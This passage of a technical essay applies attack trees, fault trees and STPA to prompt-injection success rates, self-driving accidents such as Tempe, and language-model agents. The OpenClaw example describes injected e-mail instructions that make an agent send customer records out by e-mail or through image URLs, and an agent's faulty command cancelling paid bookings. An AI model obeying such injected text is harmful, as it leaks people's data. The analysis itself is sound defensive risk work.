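Every measured rate is below the prediction. The predictions for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are rough because their one-attempt rates are rounded, but the gaps in the other rows are large. In the customer-records tree, the top-event probability with the Opus 4.5 leaf is 0.12 after one attempt. After 100 attempts, it is 0.38 using the measured rate and 0.55 using the prediction that assumes independent attempts.

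No single value of p fits the results at both ten and 100 attempts. Setting p to 1% almost exactly matches the Opus 4.5 figure after 100 attempts, but it gives 9.6% after ten, where the benchmark found 33.6%.

Repeated attempts are not independent because they share a target. Some targets are easy and some are hard, and a run of failures is evidence that this one is hard. If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is a convex function of p, so its average over a mixture of targets is at least as large as its value at the average p. Using the average rate therefore overestimates the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

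A simple mixture reproduces the Opus 4.5 curve. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0746 against 63% of the targets and never succeeds against the other 37%. The success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are then 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. Three points can't establish that any target is unbreakable, though. If each attempt against the hard targets instead had a 0.01% chance of success, the three rates would hardly change, but the success rate would reach about 86% after 10,000 attempts.

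An attack tree can represent this mixture with an AND gate over two leaves, "this target is breakable" and "one of the attempts works", using the repeated-attempt formula for the second. If two branches depend on the same weakness, they must share the first leaf. For example, suppose an attack requires injections against two agents with the same weakness, and the attacker gets 100 attempts at each. The chance of success is 0.63, but treating the agents as independent gives 0.40.

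Results from a public competition are separate evidence that targets differ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, and in 24 of those scenarios no attempt succeeded. Only about 7 scenarios would have had no success if the attempts had been spread evenly and each had the same 0.5% chance. Participants chose their own targets, so uneven effort probably explains part of the difference.

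The same competition also provides the best evidence for a fixed success rate per attempt, since successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. But that rate is for a crowd whose members switched between scenarios. For several models, successes also rose faster during some stretches, when participants may have found an effective method and reused it.

Learning raises the curve, which counteracts the effect of hard targets. If the odds of success start at 1 to 99 and improve by 2% with every attempt, the chance of success after 100 attempts is about 95%, compared with 63% without learning. The benchmark rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 probably contain little learning. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark uses a stock of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, so it measures persistence more than improvement. A measured curve below the prediction for independent attempts does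 not show that real attackers fail to learn.

Repeated attempts can also all fail. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people e-mailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret, and none of 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. If some targets are harder than others, this may have been a hard one, and the result is weaker evidence about other assistants.

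Defenders also learn. The success rate for attackers given 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. A leaf value therefore applies only to one model version, and analysts often have the success rate for only one number of attempts. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic published rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks, and Google gave no injection results.

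### Costs that depend on how often the attack is carried out

An attacker who has found a working attack can reuse it on the next victim. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the models they had first broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, a first success against Opus 4.5 takes 200 attempts on average. If each repeat then takes two attempts, ten successes take 218 attempts, whereas a leaf with a fixed success rate would give 2,000. The lower figure assumes that the same situation recurs and that nobody fixes the vulnerability in between.

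*The Cost of Repetition* (Fruböse and Hetzel, 2026) adds this kind of saving to the tree by replacing the fixed cost at a leaf with a function C(n), the total cost of carrying out the step n times. C(n) can follow Wright's law from manufacturing, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time output doubles. With a 20% reduction, a keycard that costs 100 to copy the first time costs 80 the second time and 64 the fourth, so four copies cost 314 instead of 400. Malicious software costs a lot at first and almost nothing afterwards. The cost of each repetition can also rise, for instance when every further attack makes the attacker more likely to be caught.

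At an AND gate the cost functions add, and each minimal cut set gets its own total. Damage is also a function of n, and it can level off once the attacker has hit the most valuable targets or jump when a system runs out of spare components. Inverting C(n) gives the number of executions a budget buys, and substituting that number into the damage function gives the damage for that budget. The analyst can then look for the cut set with the highest profit, the best return per unit spent, or the most damage within a budget, and these can be different cut sets.

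Their real-world example is Germany's electronic patient record. An earlier security analysis by the research institute Fraunhofer SIT had estimated a 59% chance of reading a record through the patient's own access and a 24% chance through a doctor's practice. These figures make the patient's side look like the greater risk, but one practice gives access to about 1,300 patients' records. In Fruböse and Hetzel's model, stealing the doctor's card and guessing the access data costs two units for anything from 1 to 1,300 records. Deceiving patients one at a time might cost one unit per record, which is less for a single record but more for three or more. They derived these costs from the probability categories in the earlier analysis and say that they are not calibrated estimates. The reversal doesn't depend on the exact values, because even if the practice route cost a hundred units, it would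 still cost less per record for an attacker who wanted more than a hundred records.

Sticking to one path may not be best either. In their generic example, an attacker who uses one path for the first six executions and then switches to another does better than one who follows any single path throughout, except for a short stretch around the switch. Choosing the best point to switch is a hard combinatorial problem that they leave open.

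The model handles changing costs well but not changing success rates, because it assumes that every execution succeeds. Fruböse and Hetzel suggest replacing the damage D(n) with its expected value over a random number of successes. This omits much of what matters for prompt injection, where most attempts fail and the attacker learns from the failures. The count n also doesn't record what happened in earlier attacks, so the hundredth execution has the same cost whether or not the defender has since patched the weakness. Fruböse and Hetzel accept that reuse, patching and lost access would need a sequential model that tracks state.

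### Separating the attacker from the control

A leaf's success rate depends on both the control and the attacker, which change at different times. In *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*, Lenin, Willemson and Sari propose recording them separately. In their tool, ApproxTree+, each leaf has a cost, a difficulty and a minimum time, while a separate profile lists the attacker's budget, skill and available time. An attack is feasible if the budget covers its total cost and the attacker's skill and time are enough for every step. The tool searches for the most profitable feasible attack. The analyst raises the skill level in the profile if the attacker improves, and changes the difficulty of the affected leaf if the company patches something.

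This makes updating easier, but it represents learning coarsely. Skill has only three levels. Lenin and colleagues argue that a more skilled attacker is more likely to succeed at a given leaf, but their formula gives each leaf one success probability for all attackers. An attacker who improves therefore gains access to more leaves but is no more likely to succeed at any of them. The cost of each leaf is also fixed.

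The competition data partly support a single scale of skill and difficulty. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while attacks found on the weakest models almost never worked on Opus 4.5. But some of what attackers learn applies to only one control. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defense that runs the agent a second time and compares its actions, their search algorithm succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with information about how it worked. That information would not help against an unrelated control, so a profile would need an entry for each control the attacker has studied.

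A finer version, based on the odds calculation above, sets the odds of success equal to the attacker's capability divided by the control's strength. If the success rate starts at 1%, a tenfold gain in capability raises it to 9.2%, and doubling the control's strength lowers it to 0.5%. The analyst could then let capability grow with the number of attempts. The growth rate is hard to estimate, and the published curves do not provide it because they combine learning with differences between targets.

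### Methods that have no leaf

How finely the analyst divides the leaves determines whether a new attack method makes the tree's numbers out of date or leaves the tree incomplete. A single leaf called "prompt injection succeeds" already covers methods that nobody has thought of, so a discovery only changes its number. If the analyst draws one leaf for each known method, the numbers may stay correct, but the tree has no leaf for the new method. In CAISI's 2025 test, for example, a leaf for the strongest existing attack would still have the correct value of 0.11 after the new attack had reached 0.81.

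Coarse leaves also hide the fact that one discovered attack can work against many systems. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. An analyst who had drawn those systems as separate, independent leaves would badly underestimate the chance that several are compromised together.

Attacker profiles only remove attacks from the tree, and cost functions apply only to steps already in it, so neither can add a leaf. People have to look for new methods. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions for this reason, particularly for models that resist the known attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the Gray Swan competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. A tree for a system with such an agent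 would need a review about as often.

### Repeated games

A rival approach from game theory models the attacker and defender as playing repeated rounds, each starting where the last one ended. Phetmanee, Sevegnani and Andrei, in *Rational Verification in Repeated Security Games*, build such a game from a small attack-defense tree. The attacker wants to exploit a flaw in the Chrome browser and must lure a victim to a malicious site, trigger the flaw and run a program. The defender can update the browser, block malicious sites or increase monitoring. The defender moves first in each round, and the attacker sees the move and makes the best reply. The state of the game records how far the attacker has got and which defenses are in place.

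In a two-round version, luring the victim works with probability 0.4 and the exploit with probability 0.75, and a break-in costs the defender 200. A defender who does nothing loses 0.4 × 0.75 × 200 = 60 on average. A defender who blocks the site, at a cost of 3, only if the victim takes the bait loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average. Blocking in both rounds would cost only 6, so comparing with a defender who does nothing exaggerates the benefit of adapting. The full game has ten rounds, and each round's payoffs count 10% less than those of the round before. In the full game, the best adaptive defense costs 28.5, compared with 45 for the best static one, and lowers the chance of a break-in from 10% to 7.5%. These figures come from one case with estimated probabilities and costs.

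Although the game is repeated, its attacker doesn't learn in the sense of this section. An attempt to lure a victim succeeds with probability 0.4 in every round, and the available actions and their payoffs don't change. The attacker responds only to their own progress and the defender's moves. A single tree cannot represent this exchange, but the game's numbers are fixed, as a tree's are.

A game can naturally represent learning, because its state can record what the attacker knows. An analyst could add a state called "has a working injection", in which an attempt succeeds half the time instead of once in 200, and give each attempt a chance of reaching that state. If the defender patches the weakness, the game returns to the earlier state. This would cover changes in both success rates and costs, including the patching that Fruböse and Hetzel's count leaves out. But every such addition multiplies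 the number of states, and Phetmanee and colleagues already report that larger state spaces and longer games are hard to compute. The analyst must also know what the attacker might learn, because a game can't include a method that nobody has imagined either.

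## Learned components that cause harm without failing

A car that nobody has attacked and that has no broken parts can still hit a pedestrian if its vision software does not recognise a person in an unusual place. Such software is a learned component, which means that its developers trained it on examples instead of writing rules. The *Fault Tree Handbook* allows for this kind of harm, since the drawbridge in its example opens at the wrong moment while every part works. An analyst can therefore draw a leaf called "detector misses pedestrian", but it is much harder to define exactly which event the leaf stands for and to estimate its probability.

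### Errors that depend on the scene

A pump fails at some moment, and engineers can count how often that happens in a thousand hours. A trained detector does not wear out. Its errors depend on the images it receives, so its error rate depends on where people drive it. Suppose a detector misses 90% of people who push a bicycle across the road away from a crossing, and 0.01% of all other pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 1,000 belongs to the first group, the overall miss rate is

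0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.001.

On a road where one pedestrian in ten does, the miss rate is 0.09. The probability at the leaf is now 90 times higher, although nobody has changed the software.

Engineers usually know which conditions make a pump fail more often, but they often do not know which conditions make a detector miss objects. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) points out that a detector may miss an object because of the object's surroundings, noise, or a general look of the scene that nobody can put into words.

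Errors also differ in size and duration. One missed frame rarely matters, because the car can brake a little harder afterwards, but two seconds of missed frames can make a collision unavoidable. A yes/no leaf needs a threshold somewhere between the two, and the right threshold depends on the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and how the rest of the software handles the error.

Sometimes each part behaves acceptably but the combination causes harm. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered this as a touchdown, and the computer followed its touchdown rule and switched off the thrusters in mid-air. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a similar risk in traffic. If the first car in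 a line brakes abruptly, each car behind may brake a little harder than the one in front, until two of them collide. A fault tree can represent both cases with an AND gate, but an analyst who is looking for faults has little reason to include the vibration of the legs as an event.

### The terms in ISO 21448

Car makers use ISO 26262 for faults in hardware and software, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a component's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. Conrad and Schildbach give the examples of a motorway autopilot whose specification leaves out unusual road signs and a radar whose range is too short.

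A functional insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a feature of a driving scenario that sets off a reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. Suppose a car has a functional insufficiency: its radar's field of view is too narrow for bends. This makes no difference on a straight road. But if there is a slower car ahead on a bend, which is the triggering condition, the radar detects it late and the car brakes too late to avoid hitting it.

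Conrad and Schildbach applied these terms to a motorway planner, the program that computes the car's path. They assumed accurate maps, a complete list of nearby vehicles and no hardware or software faults, and still found at least 14 insufficiencies. One arises because the planner looks only six seconds ahead, while a car braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h needs 7.2 seconds to stop. A path can therefore be free of collisions for all six seconds but end too close to a queue of stationary cars, and at too high a speed, for the car to stop in time. They found many triggering conditions for some insufficiencies. For example, a wrong-way driver, a reversing car, sudden ice or an animal on the road may leave the planner unable to find any safe path. For another insufficiency, in which a safe path exists but the program fails to find it, they knew of no specific triggering condition. Their planner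 is an optimisation program, not a trained network, so learning is not the only source of such insufficiencies.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components themselves. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, writing while it was still in preparation, describe it as guidance on deriving safety requirements for an AI component, on the quality and completeness of its data, and on measures that control its errors. In their scheme, the ISO 21448 analysis limits how often a detector may make a dangerous error, and ISO/PAS 8800 governs the evidence that the detector stays below this limit. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore helps to justify the number assigned to a leaf of a fault tree, but the analyst must already have decided which event the leaf represents.

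### The Tempe crash as a fault tree

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driving system was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The official report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

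Smart Cities Dive, citing the findings, reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At 40 miles per hour the car was then about 100 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 25 metres. *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, reports that the software kept changing its label for her. Each change reset her tracking history, so the software did not register that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary obstacle, and then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because those functions behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually, and the operator took the wheel too late.

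The top of the fault tree is easy to draw. The car hits a pedestrian if a pedestrian crosses in front of it AND the driving system does not stop the car AND the operator does not stop it. The choice of events at the next level down is arbitrary.

Three candidate leaves could explain why the system did not predict her path. They are "label keeps changing", "a new label erases the history" and "no provision for people away from crosswalks". The software ran as built in each case. Joining the leaves with an AND gate implies that fixing any one of them would have closed this branch, while an OR gate implies that Uber had to fix all three. The published facts do not show which gate is correct. If the software had kept her history, the changing labels might not have mattered, but even a steady label of "other" might not have led it to predict a crossing. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that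 its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had made extensive changes by then, so the claim does not show which of them were needed.

Uber's developers had decided to switch off emergency braking, so that leaf has probability 1. It belongs in the minimal cut set, but multiplying by 1 doesn't change the AND gate's result. In a tree whose top event is "a car hits us from behind after we brake for nothing", however, switching off an erratic braking system is a safeguard. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber also disabled the Volvo's separate factory-fitted automatic braking because it was incompatible with the self-driving system.

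The operator's branch has no natural stopping point. She was watching a video, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, so an analyst could stop at a leaf called "operator inattentive". But Fortune also reports that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit had no formal safety plan. A missing safety plan is a constant condition that makes many other leaves more likely at once, and the tree has no suitable place for it. The road could be a branch as well, since the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away and people had crossed at that spot before.

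Two competent analysts could thus draw different trees from the same report and recommend different remedies. Analysts always have some freedom in drawing a tree, but with hardware the parts list limits it. In Tempe, the analysis could not stop at a broken part because there was none.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks it is a mistake to search for a broken part. In her view, a system is safe if something enforces the limits on its behaviour, for example "the thrusters stay on until the craft is on the ground". A program, an operator, a company or a regulator can enforce such a limit, and an accident means that none of them enforced it well enough. Electronic Design's *Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs* summarises her accident model, STAMP, as treating safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing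 failures.

The lander supports her claim that reliable parts can make an unsafe system. Redundant detectors support her other claim, that adding parts often doesn't make a system safe. Two copies of one detector miss the same pedestrian at the same moment, whereas two identical pumps rarely break together. Multiplying the detectors' miss rates at an AND gate therefore gives too low a probability that both miss. The same error arose with the shared administrator's password.

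A fault tree can include an event such as "computer switches off thrusters too early", so the dispute over fault trees is mainly about how analysts find such events. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method based on Leveson's model, analysts go through the commands in a system instead of its parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to do this on real projects. STPA has four steps, which the Tempe car can illustrate.

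The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the car comes too close to a pedestrian.

The second step is to diagram the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. The driving system sends steering and brake commands to the car and receives sensor data. The operator supervises the driving system, can take the wheel, and gets information from the road and from alerts. Uber's managers control the operator through staffing, training and rules. Staffing and the safety plan, which had no clear place in the fault tree, belong to this third level.

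In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA offers four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for the brake command |
|---|---|
| Not given | no braking while a pedestrian is in the lane |
| Given when it causes a hazard | hard braking for a road sign, so that the car behind runs into this one |
| Given too early or too late | braking begins when the car can no longer stop in time |
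| Lasts too long or not long enough | the car releases the brake before it has stopped, because the pedestrian's label has changed |

ISO 21448 gives the example of a car that brakes for a sign it has misclassified. The first type fits the Tempe system for most of the 5.6 seconds, and the third type fits the last second.

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies why a controller would act this way. These explanations are called loss scenarios. Each controller has a process model, an internal picture of what it controls, which it updates from feedback. The lander's process model recorded "on the ground" because the feedback falsely indicated a touchdown. In Tempe, the vehicle's process model recorded a stationary obstacle because the system discarded the evidence of movement each time it assigned a new label. The operator's process model was also out of date because she was not looking at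 the road. A loss scenario can also begin with a flaw in the controller's rules, or with a correct command that the brakes never carry out.

STPA can represent facts that the tree could not, but the analyst in this example already knew how the accident happened. STPA helps less with accidents that have not happened yet, and its fourth step, writing scenarios, is the weakest. *STPA Step 4* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to write them, partly because new users get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

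### 103 scenarios for one hazard

Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a driverless car before any accident had happened, to find out whether the method can identify triggering conditions. They chose one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and two ways the car could cause it, by failing to stop for someone in its lane or by leaving its lane towards someone nearby.

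Using the four types of unsafe control action, the researchers identified 14 actions that could cause one of these behaviours. They set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote human driver. For the other 12, they went through STPA's list of possible causes for every part of the control structure, distinguishing between a person who had been in the lane for some time and one who had just stepped into it. This produced 103 loss scenarios. In one, the motion controller gives no brake command because the car's estimate of its own movement is poor.

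They kept 55 of the 103 as possibly connected with triggering conditions. The 48 they removed were mainly faults in control units and communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers and ordinary fault trees handle well. The counts are of entries in a table, and a finer list of causes would have changed both, so they do not show that about half of all accidents would happen without a fault. The study does show that, even for one hazard, a systematic search starting from the commands produces many scenarios in which no component has failed.

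The researchers then described 18 triggering conditions for the 55 scenarios and named the insufficiency that connected each condition to a scenario. For instance, a low sun can blind sensors that are not robust enough, and the car then reacts too late to a person. Some conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions. In a fault tree, one leaf would therefore have to feed most of the branches, and a Bayesian network can calculate how much this sharing changes the result.

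Graubohm and colleagues also note that STPA does not discover hazards, because the analyst has to supply them in the first step. If the analyst overlooks a way in which the car could behave dangerously, the analysis will also lack every scenario that follows from it. They compare STPA's purpose to that of fault tree analysis, since both look for the causes of a given hazard. They found the instructions for the fourth step too vague for this purpose and had to add a step of their own, and they leave open how to check that an analysis is thorough. STPA's distinction between a flaw in the control algorithm and a flaw in the process model was useless for the car's control units, because both flaws had the same possible causes. Completeness is thus as much of a problem for STPA as for trees, although STPA's prompts lead the analyst to look in more places.

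### Insufficiencies as leaves

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Marc Zeller of Siemens extends the component fault tree, which gives each part of a system its own small fault tree with inputs and outputs that connect it to the others. He adds two kinds of node, deficiencies and mitigations, and calls the result a Component Fault and Deficiency Tree. A deficiency is a functional insufficiency together with the condition that triggers it. A mitigation is a measure against a failure or a deficiency.

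*Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), a US patent, gives an example in which an OR gate joins "internal hardware failure" and "deficiencies of the machine-learning algorithm". An AND gate above it joins the result to a monitor that checks the algorithm while it runs, so either problem spreads beyond the component only if the monitor doesn't catch it. The patent treats a misread stop sign as a deficiency, not a failure, and suggests more training images or a second camera as mitigations.

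Zeller tried the method on a rover that brakes for obstacles, using ultrasonic sensors and a neural network that detects pedestrians. *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) describes the rover as a self-driving toy vehicle. The trees covered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. Their minimal cut sets showed which combinations of failures and deficiencies lead to a hazard and where a mitigation was missing. This is useful because engineers can see, without any probabilities, when a deficiency forms a cut set on its own, as the stolen password does in the customer-records tree.

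The patent's claim that analysts can attach probabilities to deficiencies and use the known algorithms is less convincing. Zeller's own presentation lists quantifying deficiencies as an open problem and suggests Bayesian networks as one possible solution. Splitting the deficiency into its two parts helps explain why. The insufficiency is built into the network and present on every trip, so its probability is 1. All the uncertainty is in how often the triggering condition occurs and how often it leads to an error, and both depend on the scene. Zeller also reports that it is sometimes better to draw the two parts separately. *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (Carlson, 2024) proposes using measured data for the leaves, but data from one set of roads has the same problem as the detector's miss rate above.

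Suppose the hardware fails with probability 0.0001, the algorithm errs with probability 0.01 and the monitor misses one problem in ten. If these events are independent, the component's output is wrong with probability 0.00101. If the low sun that confuses the algorithm also blinds the monitor every time, the probability rises to about 0.01. Deficiency nodes also don't settle how to draw the Tempe crash. They provide a proper symbol for "A new label erases the history", but the analyst still has to choose between the AND gate and the OR gate.

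### Counting the missed frames

Czarnecki and Kuwajima go further by defining the leaf precisely enough to measure. Their error model, STEAM, extends the ISO 21448 chain of causes from single errors to sequences of errors over time. A hazardous error pattern describes all the sequences that can lead to hazardous behaviour. Their method, MoSAFE, finds these patterns by working backwards from the car's movement to the detector.

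In their main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop five metres behind a stationary vehicle. They first check that the car is safe if everything works. Then they interrupt the braking and let the car accelerate, as it would if the vehicle ahead vanished from its data. The equations of motion show that interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, however they are spread out. If the interruptions total more than 3.57 seconds, a crash can fall into the most severe injury class.

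The approach lasts 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the car is safe if the interruption affects fewer than 19 steps. A tracker between the detector and the planner remembers an object for a while after the detector loses it. The tracker can hide missed detections but never adds any, so a collision requires at least 19 missed frames. The leaf becomes "detector misses the vehicle in 19 or more of 150 frames". It has a yes/no answer, as a fault tree requires, and its threshold follows from the physics and the software instead of the analyst's judgement.

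Consecutive missed frames are far more dangerous than scattered ones, so an average miss rate can be very misleading. Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested real driving software in a simulator, where the car stopped within 56 frames. None of the 100 runs with 23 consecutive missed frames ended in a collision. With 24 missed frames, 17% of runs did, and with 27, all did. If a detector misses 10% of frames independently, the chance that it misses 24 or more of 56 frames is about 2 in 10 billion. If it instead never sees one vehicle in ten and always sees the others, the chance is 1 in 10. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore measure how often the whole pattern of misses occurs under each kind of condition, such as fog or an unusual vehicle, and weight the results by how often cars meet these conditions. This does not require knowing which feature of an image caused a miss, so they consider it unnecessary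 to identify every triggering condition, which ISO 21448 asks for.

Their calculation predicted that the software would be safe with up to 16 missed frames, so it was conservative, mainly because it assumed that the car accelerates as hard as it can during an interruption. However, the simulations covered only one scenario, and the researchers injected the errors artificially.

The equations also show the effect of Uber's disabled emergency braking. They allow an interruption of 1.97 seconds if the car can brake at up to 8 m/s², but only 1.29 seconds if it can brake at no more than 2 m/s². The decision to do without hard braking made no difference to the Tempe calculation, where it was a factor of 1, but here it means that fewer missed frames are enough to be dangerous.

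Several inputs can go wrong together. Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw a tree in which dangerous braking results from missed detections, an underestimate of the car's own speed, or both. They add the probabilities of the first two and neglect the third, an approximation that requires the errors to be rare and independent. This is plausible for a detector and a wheel sensor but not for a camera and a lidar in the same fog, where they recommend defining one pattern for both sensors instead.

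Both methods still rely on lists that someone has to write. MoSAFE needs a separate model for each driving scenario and an allowance for scenarios nobody has thought of. Czarnecki and Kuwajima applied it to six scenarios, none of which involved steering errors. MoSAFE also does not cover Uber's staffing or missing safety plan, which STPA can at least place in a control structure. VDA (2025), the German car industry's association, lists fault tree analysis, SOTIF analysis and STPA as separate methods in its quality handbook.

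MoSAFE depends most on the boundary between the detector and the conventional software that uses its output, because that output is a distance that people can compare with the truth. Some newer driving systems consist mainly of neural networks that pass each other long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that their backward reasoning does not apply to these systems, because nobody can write down what a correct or incorrect intermediate value would be. An analyst can still include such a system in a tree, but only as a single leaf that stands for the entire driving system, without breaking it into parts.

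## Language-model agents whose actions cannot be listed in advance

A driving system can only steer, accelerate and brake, even if nobody understands the network that makes the choices. A language-model agent may be able to read files, query databases, send messages and run programs, in any order. An agent that makes ten calls with 20 tools to choose from has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about 10 trillion. Most calls also contain free text, such as a database query or the body of an e-mail, so the real number is far larger, and nobody can list everything the agent might do.

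Each leaf of an attack tree stands for a subgoal and covers every sequence of actions that achieves it. This is why Schneier's tree for a safe needs only a handful of branches, even though nobody can list everything a burglar might do. Suppose three of the agent's 20 tools can send data out of the company. About 8 trillion of the 10 trillion sequences use at least one of them, but three leaves, one per tool, cover every sequence in which data leaves through a tool.

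A tree fails to model an agent if a subgoal is missing, for instance because nobody noticed that a fourth tool can also send data out. The number of action sequences does not determine whether a tree can model the agent.

Omitting an alternative under an OR gate makes the calculated probability too low. Omitting a requirement under an AND gate makes it too high, which is the safer mistake. In the customer-records tree, an analyst who forgot that the attacker must also get the data out would give the injection branch a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.15. To support a claim that a system is safe, the analyst therefore needs complete lists under the OR gates. An extra leaf called "some other way" would make any list complete, but nobody could estimate its probability. The analyst can instead take the list from something finite, such as the system's actual connections.

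### From harms to channels

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) builds its trees this way and demonstrates the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant in which one language model can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and store long-term memories. In the scenario, a developer who runs an online booking platform gives the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram and lets it answer customers' e-mails. The agent can also query the platform's database of customer details, bookings and invoices.

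The owner first rates the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause for each asset, and the analyst turns these ratings into specific harms. The OpenClaw case has seven assets and nine harms, eight of them rated High. Each harm becomes the top event of a tree.

The objectives that an attacker must achieve are below the top event, joined by an AND gate. Each objective has several techniques under it, and each technique has several vectors, the concrete places in the system where it could work. For example, prompt injection is a technique, and "instructions hidden in a support e-mail" is a vector. The analyst takes the techniques from public catalogues of attacks and finds the vectors by looking for channels in a diagram of how data moves through the system, so there is no need to imagine sequences of calls.

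The analyst rates each vector's likelihood as Low, Moderate or High, based on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and whether existing controls would stop the attack. An objective gets the rating of its most likely vector, because an attacker will take the easiest route. The harm gets the lowest rating among its objectives, because all of them must succeed. The analyst then combines this rating with the damage to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

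In the worked example, a dishonest customer with little technical skill wants other customers' records. The customer must manipulate the model and get the data out. An e-mail attachment with hidden instructions could achieve both objectives by telling the agent to query the records and send them to an outside address. With OpenClaw's default settings, both objectives have a High likelihood and the damage is also High, so the score is 9.

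Running the agent's commands in a sandbox, a sealed environment without network access, stops the commands from sending data out. The score stays at 9, however, because OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and the agent can still e-mail the records. It can also put them in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, and the app fetches that address without anyone clicking on it. The score falls to 3, the lowest possible for a harm with High damage, only if the developer also limits e-mail to approved recipients and removes suspicious links from the agent's replies.

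The injection objective stays at High throughout, because the agent has to read customers' e-mails to do its job. The defenses work on the other input to the AND gate. A practical advantage of the tree is that it shows the developer can protect the records without solving prompt injection.

Sandboxing alone does not change the score because the score is the maximum across routes. If three routes are equally easy, closing one leaves the attacker two others. The score of 3 is fragile for the same reason, since one forgotten route with a High rating would return it to 9. OpenClaw's browser may be such a route. Van hamme and colleagues note that it also runs outside the sandbox, and neither of the two extra controls, as they describe them, limits which addresses it can open. An analyst should check whether the browser is such a route before relying on the score of 3.

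They acknowledge that the tree can only be as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues allow, but add that when someone invents a new injection technique, the analyst can see which objectives and harms it affects. This works for a new way to reach a known objective, but not for an objective that nobody has thought of. The ratings also depend on expert judgement, and the method has so far covered only a single agent, not several agents that communicate.

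The scoring rule can also underestimate the risk when there are several moderately likely routes, because it rates only the best one rather than the chance that at least one works. The minimum at the AND gate overestimates the risk when the objectives are independent, since two objectives with probability 0.5 each will both succeed with probability 0.25, not 0.5. The score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk, unlike the result for Lenin's deliberately exaggerated attacker. Van hamme and colleagues advise also counting all the feasible routes, but leave a formal way of combining them to future work.

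### A wrong command without an attacker

One of the nine harms, the corruption of booking records, can happen without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it also cancels paid bookings. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund them, and the revenue reports are wrong.

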